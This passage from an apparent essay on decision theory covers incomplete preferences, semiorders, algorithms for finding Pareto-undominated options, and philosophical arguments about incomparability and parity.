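Consistent choices also need not be sensible. Border imagines someone whose choices pass both tests even though she is so afraid of odd numbers that she prefers \$2 to \$1,001, and \$1,001 to \$1.

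### Searching a large set in parts

Someone with thousands of options may want to split them into groups, find the winners in each group and then choose among the winners. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, gave several axiomatisations of the property that makes this safe. Choices are path independent if, for any two sets $S$ and $T$,

$$C(S \cup T) = C\big(C(S) \cup C(T)\big).$$

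The search then gives the same result however one divides the options.

On finite sets, undominated choice is path independent whenever strict preference is transitive. An option that nothing in $S \cup T$ beats also survives its own group and the final. For the converse, suppose that $x$ survives the final but some $y$ in $S$ beats it. Either $y$ is undominated in $S$, or some undominated member of $S$ beats $y$ and so, by transitivity, beats $x$. In both cases an option that beats $x$ reached the final, so $x$ could not have survived it. (The argument is the same if $y$ is in $T$.)

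Acyclicity is not enough. Suppose an inspector is willing to compare two delivery plans only if they differ on a single score, and then prefers the one with the higher score. She has three plans:

- $a$ = (3, 2)
- $b$ = (2, 2)
- $c$ = (2, 1)

She prefers $a$ to $b$ because it is faster, and $b$ to $c$ because it is safer. She does not compare $a$ with $c$, which differ in both speed and safety. Only $a$ is undominated in the whole set. But if she runs a knockout and starts with $a$ against $b$, she eliminates $b$, then keeps both $a$ and $c$ because she cannot compare them. The knockout wrongly keeps $c$ because $b$, the only plan she prefers to it, has already been eliminated. Had she started with $b$ against $c$, she would have finished with $a$ alone.

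The Pareto order fixes this by comparing $a$ with $c$ directly, even though the order is incomplete. Path independence is therefore an argument for transitive strict preference, but not for a total preorder.

A total preorder lets the searcher keep a single winner from each group, because that winner is at least as good as everything else in the group. Under a partial order, the delivery company has to keep every undominated plan. Suppose it looks at A and B first, finds both undominated, and keeps only B to save trouble. If it then meets A−, which it can't compare with B, it may switch to A− and end up with a plan worse than A, which it threw away. With $n$ options, a total preorder lets the company find a best one in a single pass of $n-1$ comparisons. If no two options are comparable, confirming that all $n$ are undominated means checking all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs.

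### Replacing the ordering with numbers

A utility function $u$ represents a preference if

$$u(x) \ge u(y) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad x \succsim y.$$

Choosing a best option then means maximising $u$. Any two numbers are comparable, and "at least as large as" is transitive, so only a total preorder can have such a function. If the company gives each plan the sum of its scores, A and B both get 4 and A− gets 3. This ranks B above A−, although the company has not made that comparison.

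A total preorder on finitely many options can be represented by a utility function $u$, where $u(x)$ is the number of options that $x$ beats. It follows, as Tyson notes, that choices from all subsets of a finite set maximise some utility function exactly when they satisfy alpha and beta.

Counting no longer works if an option can beat infinitely many others, but a weighted count does, as long as the options can be listed as $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$. Give the $n$th option on the list the weight $2^{-n}$, and let

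$$u(x) = \sum_{n \,:\, x \text{ beats } x_n} 2^{-n}.$$

The weights add up to at most 1, so the sum is always finite. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then $x$ beats everything that $y$ beats, so $u(x) \ge u(y)$. If $x$ beats $y$, the sum for $x$ also includes the weight of $y$, so $u(x) > u(y)$. Every total preorder on a countable set therefore has a utility function.

A total preorder on an uncountable set may have no real-valued function that represents it. The standard counterexample, which Gérard Debreu published in 1954, is the lexicographic order on the plane. Suppose each plan has a speed score and a safety score, written as a pair, and each score can be any real number. Plans are ranked by speed, with safety used only to break ties. If some function $u$ represented this order, then for each speed $s$, $u(s,1)$ would be greater than $u(s,0)$, and there would be a rational number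 between them. These intervals would not overlap for different speeds, because if $t$ is greater than $s$, even the less safe plan $(t,0)$ beats $(s,1)$. Each real number $s$ would therefore have a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational ones.

A total preorder has a utility function exactly when some countable set of options separates all its strict preferences, meaning that whenever $x$ beats $y$, some member $d$ of that set satisfies $x \succsim d \succsim y$. In the lexicographic order, only plans with speed $s$ lie between $(s,1)$ and $(s,0)$, so the set would need a different member for every speed. Since there are uncountably many speeds, no countable set is enough, and the order has no utility function.

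This matters little in practice. If both scores are whole numbers from 0 to 9, then ten times the speed score plus the safety score represents the lexicographic order. If the scores are rational numbers, the weighted count represents it, though no company would want to use the formula. Even if the scores can be any real numbers, every non-empty compact set of plans has a best plan under this order, so optimisation is possible without a utility function. Where a utility function exists, it represents only the order, so any other function that ranks the options in the same way would do equally well. Utilities that also rank lotteries need further assumptions.

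### Four hundred and one cups of coffee

The main objection to total preorders is that they require indifference to be transitive. The economist W. E. Armstrong argued in the 1930s that it is not always so, and *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) built a theory around the point. Luce imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. She is given 401 cups, in which the sugar increases from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. She cannot taste the difference between any cup and the next, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

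A total preorder would require the drinker either to distinguish some pair of neighbouring cups or to be indifferent to the four extra cubes. Border's microgram example has the same form. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, write that the usual assumption credits people with virtually perfect powers of discrimination.

Luce's reply was to weaken the ordering just enough to allow for a threshold. In a semiorder, each option has a number $u(x)$, and

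$$x \text{ beats } y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(x) > u(y) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference that the chooser fails to notice, and is the same for all options. Options closer together than this tie. Semiorders are the interval orders in which every option's range has the same length. They can also be defined without numbers. Strict preference is a semiorder if nothing beats itself and two further conditions hold:

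- If $a$ beats $b$ and $c$ beats $d$, then $a$ beats $d$ or $c$ beats $b$.
- If $a$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $c$, then any option $d$ either loses to $a$ or beats $c$.

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that preferences on a finite set can be represented with a fixed threshold if and only if they meet these conditions.

In a semiorder, strict preference is still transitive, because two noticeable differences in the same direction add up to a noticeable one. Every finite set therefore has an undominated option, every dominated option in it is worse than some undominated one, and searching the set in parts gives the right answer. But a semiorder can violate beta. Suppose the drinker notices a difference only if it is more than half a cube, which is 50 steps. If the only options are cups 40 and 80, she may take either. If we add cup 0, which she prefers to cup 80 but not to cup 40,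 she may still take cup 40 but not cup 80.

A semiorder also determines a total preorder. The drinker cannot tell cup 40 from cup 41, but cup 40 is noticeably better than cup 91 and cup 41 is not. If we rank $x$ at least as high as $y$ whenever $x$ beats everything that $y$ beats and loses only to things that $y$ also loses to, the result is a total preorder, which in this example puts all 401 cups in order of sweetness. Someone who wants to defend transitive ties can say that this is her real preference and that she merely cannot taste every difference. I think that is a fair description of coffee, where sweetness is a quantity and there are plenty of other cups to compare with. But it doesn't help her choose between cups 40 and 41 when those are the only two available.

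Rejecting any option that ties with a rejected one might restore beta, but it can leave nothing to choose. Bradley proposes such a rule for incomplete preferences. It removes every dominated option, then everything that ties with a removed option, and so on until it can remove nothing more. Applied to all 401 cups, it first removes cups 51 to 400, because cup 0 beats them all. It then removes cups 1 to 50, because they tie with cup 51, and finally cup 0, because it ties with cup 1, so no cup is left. Bradley proves that the rule leaves at least one option in every finite set exactly when no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, and the cups form a cycle that does contain one.

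The threshold $\delta$ can also vary. Tyson lets it grow as the set of options becomes more complicated, and then alpha fails instead of beta. In his example, four options $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$ have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. Faced with all four, the chooser notices only that $w$ is worse than the rest, so she accepts $x$, $y$ or $z$. Without $w$, the choice is simpler, so she sees that $z$ is better than the other two and accepts only $z$. Alpha fails because $x$ is acceptable in the larger set but not in the smaller one. Tyson uses this to give a foundation for satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for taking an option that is good enough.

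### Explaining choices by undominated options

If beta is too strong a requirement, we can ask the weaker question of which choices consist of the undominated options of some preference. Bossert and colleagues think this question matters because the undominated options may be the Pareto-efficient ones for a group of people, or the ones that a person would not reject under any of the preferences she might later have.

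When every finite set is feasible, the answer needs two more conditions. Gamma requires that an option permitted in $S$ and in $T$ also be permitted in $S \cup T$. The discard condition, which Tyson calls adjunct expansion, requires that removing only rejected options never make another rejected option permitted. As *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) recounts, Sen showed that choices fit a preference relation exactly when alpha and gamma hold. Tyson sets this beside the results for stronger orderings:

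| Choices are the undominated options of | exactly when they satisfy |
|---|---|
| an acyclic strict preference | alpha and gamma |
| a transitive strict preference | alpha, gamma and the discard condition |
| a total preorder | alpha and beta |
| a total order | alpha and beta, with one option permitted in each set |

The inspector's plans satisfy the first row but not the second. She accepts only $a$ from all three, but if the rejected plan $b$ is removed, $c$ becomes acceptable.

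Alpha and the discard condition together are equivalent to path independence, which does not imply gamma. Suppose one manager ranks three plans $x$, $z$, $y$ from best to worst, another ranks them $y$, $z$, $x$, and the firm keeps each manager's favourite. It keeps $x$ and $y$ from the full set, and both plans from every pair. These choices are path independent, because each manager's favourite is kept at every stage, however the choice is split into stages. But no preference makes the chosen plans exactly the undominated ones. Since the firm keeps $z$ from every pair, neither $x$ nor $y$ could be preferred to it, so $z$ would also have to be chosen from the full set.

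Real data rarely cover every finite set. Bossert and colleagues give a test that works for any family of feasible sets. It assigns each rejected option a blocker, an option from the same set that can account for the rejection. An option must never be accepted from a set that contains its blocker, and no two options may block each other. The choices are the undominated options of some preference exactly when such an assignment exists. Suppose someone accepts only $x$ from $\{x,y,z\}$ but only $y$ from $\{x,y\}$. Only $y$ could block $x$ in the pair, but she accepted $x$ when $y$ was present in the larger set, so no preference fits. If the test also rules out chains of blockers that lead back to their start, it identifies the choices that an acyclic strict preference can explain.

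Bossert and colleagues also prove that transitive but incomplete preferences can explain exactly the same undominated choices as complete preferences whose strict part is transitive. Turning every incomparable pair into a tie converts the first kind into the second. This changes no strict preference, so the undominated options stay the same, though the ties may no longer be transitive. In the coffee example, cup 0 beats cup 80 and cup 40 ties with both. In the delivery example, plan A beats A− and B is incomparable with both. The permitted choices match in every corresponding set.

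Choices among more plans can at least rule out a fixed threshold for noticing differences. Under the Pareto order, (3, 1) beats (2, 1), which beats (1, 1), while (0, 3) is incomparable with all three. A semiorder does not allow this, since any option that (3, 1) does not beat would have to beat (1, 1). A company that keeps (0, 3) alongside each of the others is therefore not just failing to notice small differences. Its choices still fit a complete preference in which (0, 3) ties with all three plans, so finding out whether it judges them equally good or has made no judgement requires evidence beyond which plans it permits.

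## How far does a partial order guide a choice?

### Choosing without a best option

A partial order can leave a chooser with several undominated options and no best one, as the Pareto order leaves the delivery company with plans A and B. Someone who requires a best option then cannot act. In his 1997 paper, Sen argued against this requirement using the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves to death between two haystacks. In the usual version, the donkey finds the haystacks equally good. Both are then best, since each is at least as good as the other and better than starving, so the donkey could eat even if it required a best option. Sen was more interested in a donkey that cannot rank the haystacks. It has no best option, but both haystacks are undominated and better than starving.

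If the donkey waits for a best option, it starves, which is the only outcome it ranks below another it could have had. Waiting is itself one of its options, so a donkey that takes any undominated option will not wait. The donkey can follow this rule without ranking the haystacks, though the rule doesn't determine which one it should eat.

Sen also distinguished two kinds of incompleteness. In tentative incompleteness, the chooser has not yet ranked a pair of options, but might do so with more thought or information. In assertive incompleteness, she claims that neither option is at least as good as the other.

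The difference affects whether the company should choose now. If it cannot compare A with B because accident figures are due in a week, they may be worth the delay. If it already has every relevant figure and holds that speed and injuries cannot be weighed against each other, it gains nothing by waiting. A and B are the undominated plans in both cases.

Under tentative incompleteness, a company that picks B today may later conclude that A was better. It takes no such risk in rejecting A−, provided that further thought only adds comparisons and does not reverse its existing strict preferences. If a plan is best under the company's finished preference, no plan beats it then, so none beats it under today's preference, and it is therefore among today's undominated plans. How much this narrows the choice depends on how many plans are undominated.

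### Building the undominated set one option at a time

Jansson, Botta and Richter (2026), in *Optimization under uncertainty*, give a short program that finds the undominated members of a finite list of scores. It keeps a list of survivors, which is empty at first, and adds the options one at a time. It compares each newcomer $x$ with the survivors in turn. For each survivor $p$ there are three cases (they minimise, so "better" is reversed here):

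1. If $p$ beats $x$ or has the same scores, the program discards $x$ and stops.
2. If $x$ beats $p$, then $x$ takes the place of $p$, and the program removes any later survivors that $x$ also beats.
3. If neither beats the other, the program keeps $p$ and moves on to the next survivor.

A newcomer that reaches the end of the list without losing joins the survivors.

The first two cases save work because strict preference is transitive and no survivor beats another. If $p$ beats $x$, then $x$ cannot beat another survivor $q$, because $p$ would then beat $q$. If $x$ beats $p$, then no other survivor can beat $x$, because that survivor would then beat $p$.

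The program has no such shortcut in the third case, when the newcomer and a survivor are incomparable. Suppose the survivors are B = (1, 3) and A− = (2, 1), and the company adds A = (3, 1). A is incomparable with B, and B is incomparable with A−, but A beats A−. If the program added A to the list as soon as it found A incomparable with B, it would wrongly keep A−. Incomparability is not transitive, as Jansson and colleagues point out, so the program may have to compare a newcomer with every survivor.

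The program keeps only one copy of each undominated score. A second step collects every action with one of these scores, so two actions with the same undominated score both remain.

Jansson and colleagues test the program with QuickCheck, a tool that generates random inputs and searches for counterexamples. They check that the survivors all come from the original list, that no survivor beats another, and that every discarded score loses to some survivor. The last condition means that for every plan the company rejects, it has kept a better one. They also note that one can process parts of a list separately and merge the results, which applies path independence.

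### How many comparisons does this take?

Under a total preorder, a single pass finds a best option among 1,000 in 999 comparisons. If no two options are comparable, the one-at-a-time program takes 499,500, because it has to compare each new option with every earlier one.

Between these extremes, the number of comparisons depends on the order's width, $w$, the size of its largest set of mutually incomparable options. The program never has more than $w$ survivors at once, so it makes fewer than $wn$ comparisons. In *Sorting and Selection in Posets*, Daskalakis and colleagues (2007) gave algorithms that use on the order of $wn$ comparisons and proved that no algorithm could improve on them by more than a factor of about two.

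One of their randomised algorithms needs about $\frac{w+1}{2}n$ comparisons on average when the width $w$ is fixed and the number of elements $n$ is large. *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding Minimal Elements in Bounded-Width Posets* (2026) proves that this leading term is the smallest possible for a randomised algorithm that always gives the right answer.

Suppose the options form $w$ separate chains, with no ranking between options from different chains, and arrive in random order. A program that keeps only the options not yet beaten will, after a while, hold the best option so far from each chain, and most newcomers will lose to the one from their own chain. If the program checks the kept options in random order, it finds the one that beats such a newcomer after $(w+1)/2$ comparisons on average. This is one comparison per newcomer for a single chain, as under a total order, and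 5.5 for ten chains.

These counts assume that the chooser can learn about the options only by comparing them in pairs. If she has their scores, she can also sort them. With two scores, the company can list its plans from fastest to slowest, then go down the list and keep each plan that is safer than all the faster ones. It has to compare each plan only with the safest so far. (If plans tie on speed, it lists the safest first.)

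For more criteria, some methods split the list in half, solve each half and combine the answers. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) reports that these methods have good worst-case guarantees but usually perform worse in practice than going through the options one at a time. That approach works best when few options survive, and slows down rapidly when many do.

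Scoring the options may take much longer than comparing them. Jansson and colleagues mention a fusion reactor simulator that takes about six minutes per run on an ordinary processor. In a simpler benchmark, they sample 250,000 settings, which would take almost three years at six minutes each. They also use an evolutionary method, which looks for new candidates near those it has kept so far, and get a similar picture of the undominated set from a tenth as many settings.

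### How many options survive?

Suppose that the company has 1,000 plans, that every speed and safety score is independent of the others, and that no two plans share a score. List the plans from fastest to slowest. The $k$th plan is undominated exactly when it is the safest of the first $k$, because only a faster plan could beat it. Each of the first $k$ plans is equally likely to be the safest, so the chance is $1/k$. The expected number of undominated plans is therefore

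$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000} \approx 7.5.$$

With a third criterion, such as cost, the $k$th fastest plan is undominated exactly when none of the $k-1$ faster plans beats it on both safety and cost. By the two-criterion result, on average $H_k = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ of the $k$ fastest plans are undominated on safety and cost. Each of the $k$ is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability for the $k$th fastest is $H_k/k$. Adding these probabilities for all 1,000 plans gives an expected total of about 28.8 undominated plans.

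The same step works for any number of criteria. Let $p_{d,n}$ be the chance that a given option among $n$ is undominated on $d$ criteria. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, list several well-known exact formulas for it, including

$$p_{1,n} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad p_{d,n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} p_{d-1,u}.$$

The expected number of undominated options is $n \, p_{d,n}$. It is the same for all continuous distributions of scores, because dominance depends only on the rankings.

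The table applies the formula to 1,000 options. Its last column adds up the expected number of survivors at the time each new option is examined. This sum is an upper limit on the average number of comparisons the one-at-a-time program makes.

| Criteria | Expected undominated options | Average comparisons, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 999 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6,500 |
| 3 | 28.8 | 22,300 |
| 5 | 157 | 103,000 |
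| 7 | 401 | 235,000 |
| 8 | 537 | 302,000 |
| 10 | 765 | 405,000 |

The Pareto order rules out more than 99% of the options when there are two criteria, but less than a quarter when there are ten. With ten criteria, identifying the options it rules out can take hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

For a fixed number of criteria $d$ and very large $n$, the expected number of undominated options is close to $(\ln n)^{d-1}/(d-1)!$, as Ilienko and Jin (2026) recount in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*. But 1,000 options are too few for this approximation when there are many criteria. With ten criteria, it gives 99 undominated options when the expected number is 765, making the order look far more selective than it is.

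Jacobovic and Zuk show that, for continuous scores, undominated options go from few to many when the number of criteria is around $\ln n$. As $n$ grows, the chance that a given option is undominated tends to 0 if the number of criteria stays below $c \ln n$ for some fixed $c < 1$, and to 1 if it stays above $c \ln n$ for some fixed $c > 1$. For 1,000 options, $\ln n$ is about 6.9, and in the table undominated options become a majority between seven and eight criteria.

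With still more criteria, almost no two options are comparable. If scores are independent, a given option is at least as good as another on all $d$ criteria with probability $2^{-d}$. There are $n(n-1)$ ways to pick a first and a second option, so the expected number of comparable pairs is $n(n-1)/2^d$, as Bhattacharjee, Ilienko and colleagues (2026) note in *From Gaussian to stable and back*. With 1,000 options and ten criteria, about 976 of the 499,500 pairs are comparable on average. With twenty criteria, the average is about one.

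Ilienko and Jin prove that, among $n$ options, dominated options disappear at around $2.885 \ln n$ criteria, which is about 20 criteria for 1,000 options. Near this threshold, the number of dominated options approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so with 20 criteria the chance that none of the 1,000 options is dominated is about 39%.

The average can be misleading, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in a narrow range below the threshold, between about 2.32 and 2.46 times $\ln n$ criteria, the number of dominated options varies mainly because of rare options that happen to be good on every criterion and so beat unusually many others.

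### Conflicting criteria and coarse scores

The assumption of independent scores is often too optimistic. Chen and colleagues give the example of travellers looking for a cheap hotel near the beach, where hotels closer to the beach tend to cost more. When two criteria conflict in this way, the number of undominated options can grow like $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\ln n$. For 1,000 options, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 32 and $\ln n$ is about 7, though the number of undominated options also depends on constant factors. That number can range from one, when the criteria agree perfectly, to all $n$, when every gain on one criterion is a loss on the other.

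Coarse scores can also produce many undominated options, in this case because options tie. Suppose each plan passes or fails three independent tests, with a one-half chance of passing each. Jacobovic and Zuk's formula for such scores implies that about an eighth of a large set of plans will be undominated. With 1,000 plans, these are the 125 or so that pass all three tests. That is more than the 28.8 expected with continuous scores, but these plans all tie, so each is best and the company can choose any of them without leaving a comparison unmade. The number of undominated options therefore does not by itself measure how much an ordering leaves undecided.

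### What extra criteria cost

For a chooser with many criteria, these results are in tension with Wellman and Doyle's advice to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover every consequence the agent cares about. Under the Pareto order, adding detail often reduces guidance. If no two options share a score, an extra criterion cannot make an undominated option dominated, because any option that beat it on the longer list of criteria would also have beaten it on the shorter one. The extra criterion can only make dominated options undominated, and a trivial criterion can do this to as many options as an important one.

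If scores can tie, an extra criterion may also remove options from the undominated set. Jansson and colleagues give an example in which every option has the same first score, so all of them are undominated. Adding a second score that differs between options leaves only one undominated.

Some partial orders give more guidance than the Pareto order when there are many criteria. The Pareto order treats two plans as incomparable even if one is far better on nine criteria and very slightly worse on the tenth, though most people would prefer that plan. A chooser who is willing to make such judgements has a partial order with more comparisons, and may have far fewer undominated options, even if she still cannot rank every pair.

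### Narrowing the undominated set

*Targeting in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Schwind, Everaere and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to shorten a list of undominated options: selecting a fixed number that are as far apart as possible, or selecting a subset that represents the whole range. Neither method ranks the options it keeps above those it leaves out, and the chooser still has to decide between the ones that remain.

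Their own method starts from an option the chooser likes, which they call the target (not to be confused with the target variable). In their example, Agathe points to a laptop with a long battery life, average connectivity and a slow processor. She travels often and cares about the battery, so the shop assistant should look for laptops with an even longer battery life, not ones with fast processors. In the formal version, a criterion is relevant if the target scores above zero, or some other chosen threshold, on it. The higher the target scores on a criterion, the more that criterion counts.

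Ignoring criteria can shorten the list considerably. If only three of ten criteria are relevant and scores are independent, the expected number of undominated laptops among 1,000 falls from 765 to about 29. Schwind and colleagues then consider which requirements would be reasonable for a method that narrows the choice further. Two of their requirements are that the method always select something from a non-empty set, and that if some options become unavailable but at least one selected option remains, it select exactly the previously selected options that are still available.

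These two requirements are the conditions of Arrow's theorem, so a method that meets them picks the best options under some total preorder, which may differ between targets. Schwind and colleagues prove that a method that also meets three more requirements must combine the relevant scores into a single number and maximise it. One of the three is that the method never selects an option that another beats on the relevant criteria. The method therefore narrows the undominated set by adding the comparisons that the Pareto order lacks, using Agathe's choice of target as evidence of how she would make them.

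One might want such a method never to recommend an option that is worse than the target on a relevant criterion. One might also want it to allow trade-offs, so that if the target scores equally on two criteria, a gain on one can make up for an equal loss on the other. Schwind and colleagues show that no method that always selects something can do both. Suppose the target scores (2, 2) and the only other option scores (3, 1). A method that allows trade-offs must select both or neither. Since it always selects something, it must select both, and so it recommends an option that is worse than the target on the second criterion.

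If the method guarantees that nothing it recommends is worse than the target on any relevant criterion, and the target is available and undominated on those criteria, it can select only the target and options with the same scores. Agathe would then get back the laptop she pointed to, or one that matches it. Any other laptop the assistant could recommend would be worse in some respect she cares about.

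## Should missing comparisons be filled in, and how?

Whether it makes sense to complete a preference ordering depends partly on why it has gaps. When Agathe's shop assistant ranks laptops for her, the assistant adds comparisons that she has not made herself. The assistant is trying to guess how much she thinks battery life is worth, or making up a view for her if she has none.

### A slightly better legal career

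The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career, say with a higher salary, would be better than the musical one. But it doesn't seem better, so apparently the two original careers are not equally good either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the general form of what Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, calls the small-improvement argument. Suppose that neither A nor B is better than the other, that A+ is better than A, and that A+ is not better than B. Then A and B cannot be equally good, because if they were, anything better than A would also be better than B. Similar arguments about preferences are older. Luce published one in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa.

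The delivery plans fit this pattern only because the Pareto order allows no trade-offs between speed and safety. In Raz's example, by contrast, the person may trade salary against music however she likes and still cannot rank the careers.

Poor discrimination can produce the same pattern. If Luce's coffee drinker notices only differences of more than 50 steps, she can't tell cup 200 from cup 170. Cup 140 is noticeably better than cup 200 but not than cup 170. But any cup noticeably better than cup 140 is also noticeably better than cup 170, so a second noticeable improvement is enough to produce a preference. So if the legal career can improve noticeably twice in a row without becoming better than the musical one, a fixed threshold does not explain the missing comparison.

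A choice can also feel hard when no comparison is missing. James Griffin pointed out that what we give up is often irreplaceable, even if what we get is better. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate.

### Four explanations of the gap

The simplest explanation is that one career is better, or the two tie, and the person doesn't know which. The small-improvement argument then fails at its first step, because she concludes that neither career is better when she just doesn't know whether one is. A small rise in salary doesn't settle the comparison because it is small compared with her uncertainty. On this view there is a correct way to fill the gap, and she should look for it if the information is worth the trouble, though she can only guess if she has to choose first.

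John Broome attributes the gap to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot be used to distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Broome goes further and argues that incomparability and vagueness cannot coexist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several counterexamples to a principle he relies on. The vagueness explanation does not depend on that argument, because "better" is probably vague in some cases anyway. If this explanation is right, each way of making "better" precise that agrees with the clear cases gives a completion. Picking one is like setting a legal age of adulthood, where some line is needed but several would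 do.

Raz himself thought that the options really are incomparable. If so, any completion misdescribes them, since it ranks or equates two things that are neither ranked nor equal. Completion can also do harm. In one of his examples, someone offers a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks the offer causes indignation partly because people in such relationships regard companionship and money as incomparable. He does not claim that companionship is worth more, but he thinks a person who puts a price on the month is no longer capable of that kind of companionship. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

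Chang's own explanation is that options can be on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative either. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

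Chang's argument looks like the old one that removing a single grain never turns a heap into something else. Elson (2014) makes this objection in *Heaps and Chains*, arguing that Chang's reasoning relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang had anticipated the objection and denies that her hard cases are borderline cases of a vague word. If she is right, a completed ordering still misdescribes the options, because it has no place for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, but a person can have good reason to choose either option.

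Parity also affects Sen's distinction between best and undominated options. In *Rationality, comparability and maximization*, Qizilbash (2002) analyses parity formally and distinguishes two notions of "at least as good as". If the phrase means "better or exactly as good", two careers on a par are both undominated and neither is best. If it also covers options on a par, each career is at least as good as the other, so both are best. Sen rejected the requirement that there be a best option, but under this second definition the requirement would not prevent a choice between the two careers.

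However, the broader notion does not give a total preorder, because it is not transitive. It makes the original legal career at least as good as the musical one, and the musical one at least as good as the better-paid legal career. If it were transitive, the original legal career would also be at least as good as the better-paid one, but it isn't.

On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, people can fill in a missing comparison in their own preferences without filling it in the ordering of value. He counts one option as better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two as on a par if we may rationally prefer either. If careers in law and music are on a par, a lawyer and a clarinettist can have opposite preferences between them without either being mistaken.

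### There is always a completion, and usually there are many

Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order has an extension to a total order. The result carries over to preorders, where the extension is a total preorder that keeps the existing ties. With finitely many options, one can build a completion one judgement at a time:

1. Take an incomparable pair and declare one of them, $x$, better than the other, $y$.
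2. Add what transitivity requires, so that everything at least as good as $x$ now beats everything that $y$ is at least as good as.
3. Repeat until no incomparable pair is left.

None of these steps can reverse an earlier judgement. A conflict would need some $p$ and $q$ such that $y$ is at least as good as $q$, $q$ is already at least as good as $p$, and $p$ is at least as good as $x$. But then, by transitivity, $y$ would already be at least as good as $x$, and the pair would not have been incomparable.

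For infinite sets, the usual proof relies on Zorn's lemma and does not give a procedure for filling in the missing comparisons. Lahiri (1999), in *Zorns Lemma in Rational Choice Theory*, calls Szpilrajn's paper the first significant use of the lemma in that field.

The theorem doesn't single out one completion. The three delivery plans have five, because the company can put B above A, level with A, between A and A−, level with A−, or below A−. The number grows quickly. *Incomplete Preferences and Learning over a Finite Choice Set* (Abul Naga and Papi, 2019) notes that $n$ options with no comparisons between them have $n!$ extensions to a total order. For ten options, that is more than 3.6 million.

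The number of completions in which a plan is alone at the top is no guide to whether it is better, because adding a poor plan that nobody would choose can increase another plan's share. A is alone at the top in three of the five completions, and B in only one. Suppose the company adds a plan scoring (1.5, 1), which is worse than A− and incomparable with B. There are now seven completions, and A is alone at the top in five of them.

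Agreement among all the total orders that extend a partial order is more informative than agreement among a majority of them, but it adds no new comparisons. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller showed in 1941 that a strict partial order is the intersection of all the strict total orders that extend it. So if one plan ranks above another in every extension, it already did in the original partial order.

Banerjee and Pattanaik (1996), in *A note on a property of maximal sets and choice*, proved that an option is undominated exactly when it is best under at least one completion. A dominated option is never best, because every completion keeps the preference against it. An undominated option $x$ becomes best if we rank it above every feasible option that is incomparable with it and then complete the rest. This reverses no existing preference, since a conflict would again require one of those options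 to have been at least as good as $x$ already.

If a company has finitely many plans, adopting any completion will lead it to an undominated plan, and it can get whichever undominated plan it likes by choosing a suitable completion. The original ordering gives no reason to prefer one completion to another. With infinitely many options, a careless completion can leave no undominated option. Pollock's wine keeps getting better, so drinking it on any day is worse than drinking it later. Giving the wine away is undominated if nobody has compared that with drinking it. If the owner decides that giving it away is worse than drinking it on day 5, she has no undominated option left.

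Abul Naga and Papi treat completion as learning. In one example, a person begins with no comparisons among $x$, $y$ and $z$. She learns first that $x$ beats $y$, then that $z$ beats $y$, and finally that $x$ beats $z$. Her undominated options shrink from all three to $x$ and $z$, and then to $x$ alone. Under their axioms, each stage keeps every earlier comparison, so she reaches a complete ordering after finitely many stages, though the ordering she reaches depends on what she learns. The model excludes changes of mind, such as later deciding that $y$ is better than $x$, which would bring back an option she had ruled out.

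### Scores and weights

People who need to choose seldom write out a completion and are more likely to use a score. In a post on a statistics blog, Phil Price argued that choosing a favourite phone means combining speed, cost and battery life into a single preference scale. One commenter replied that preferring A to B, C and D takes only three comparisons, and that the preferences among B, C and D could even form a cycle.

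Price himself raised a harder case. A phone that is fast, cheap and long-lived beats all the others, but then it becomes more expensive and no phone is better in every way. He asked whether the buyer suddenly acquires a preference function. She need not have had one before, because the gaps in her preferences made no difference while one phone was best in every way. Now she has a reason to think about them.

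A score is safe to use if it gives $x$ a higher number than $y$ whenever $x$ beats $y$. An option with the highest score is then undominated, because anything that beat it would score higher. Maximising a score without this property can lead to a dominated option. Suppose the company values balance and chooses the plan with the smallest gap between its speed and safety scores. The gap is 2 for A and B but 1 for A−, so the company picks A−, which is slower than A and no safer.

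A weighted sum of the criteria is safe under the Pareto order if every weight is positive. (If speed had a weight of zero and B were unavailable, A and A− would tie, and the company might take A−.) But weighted sums cannot reach every undominated option. Consider three plans that score (0, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 0) on speed and safety. None beats another. If speed has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, their weighted scores are

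$$3(1-w), \qquad 1, \qquad 3w.$$

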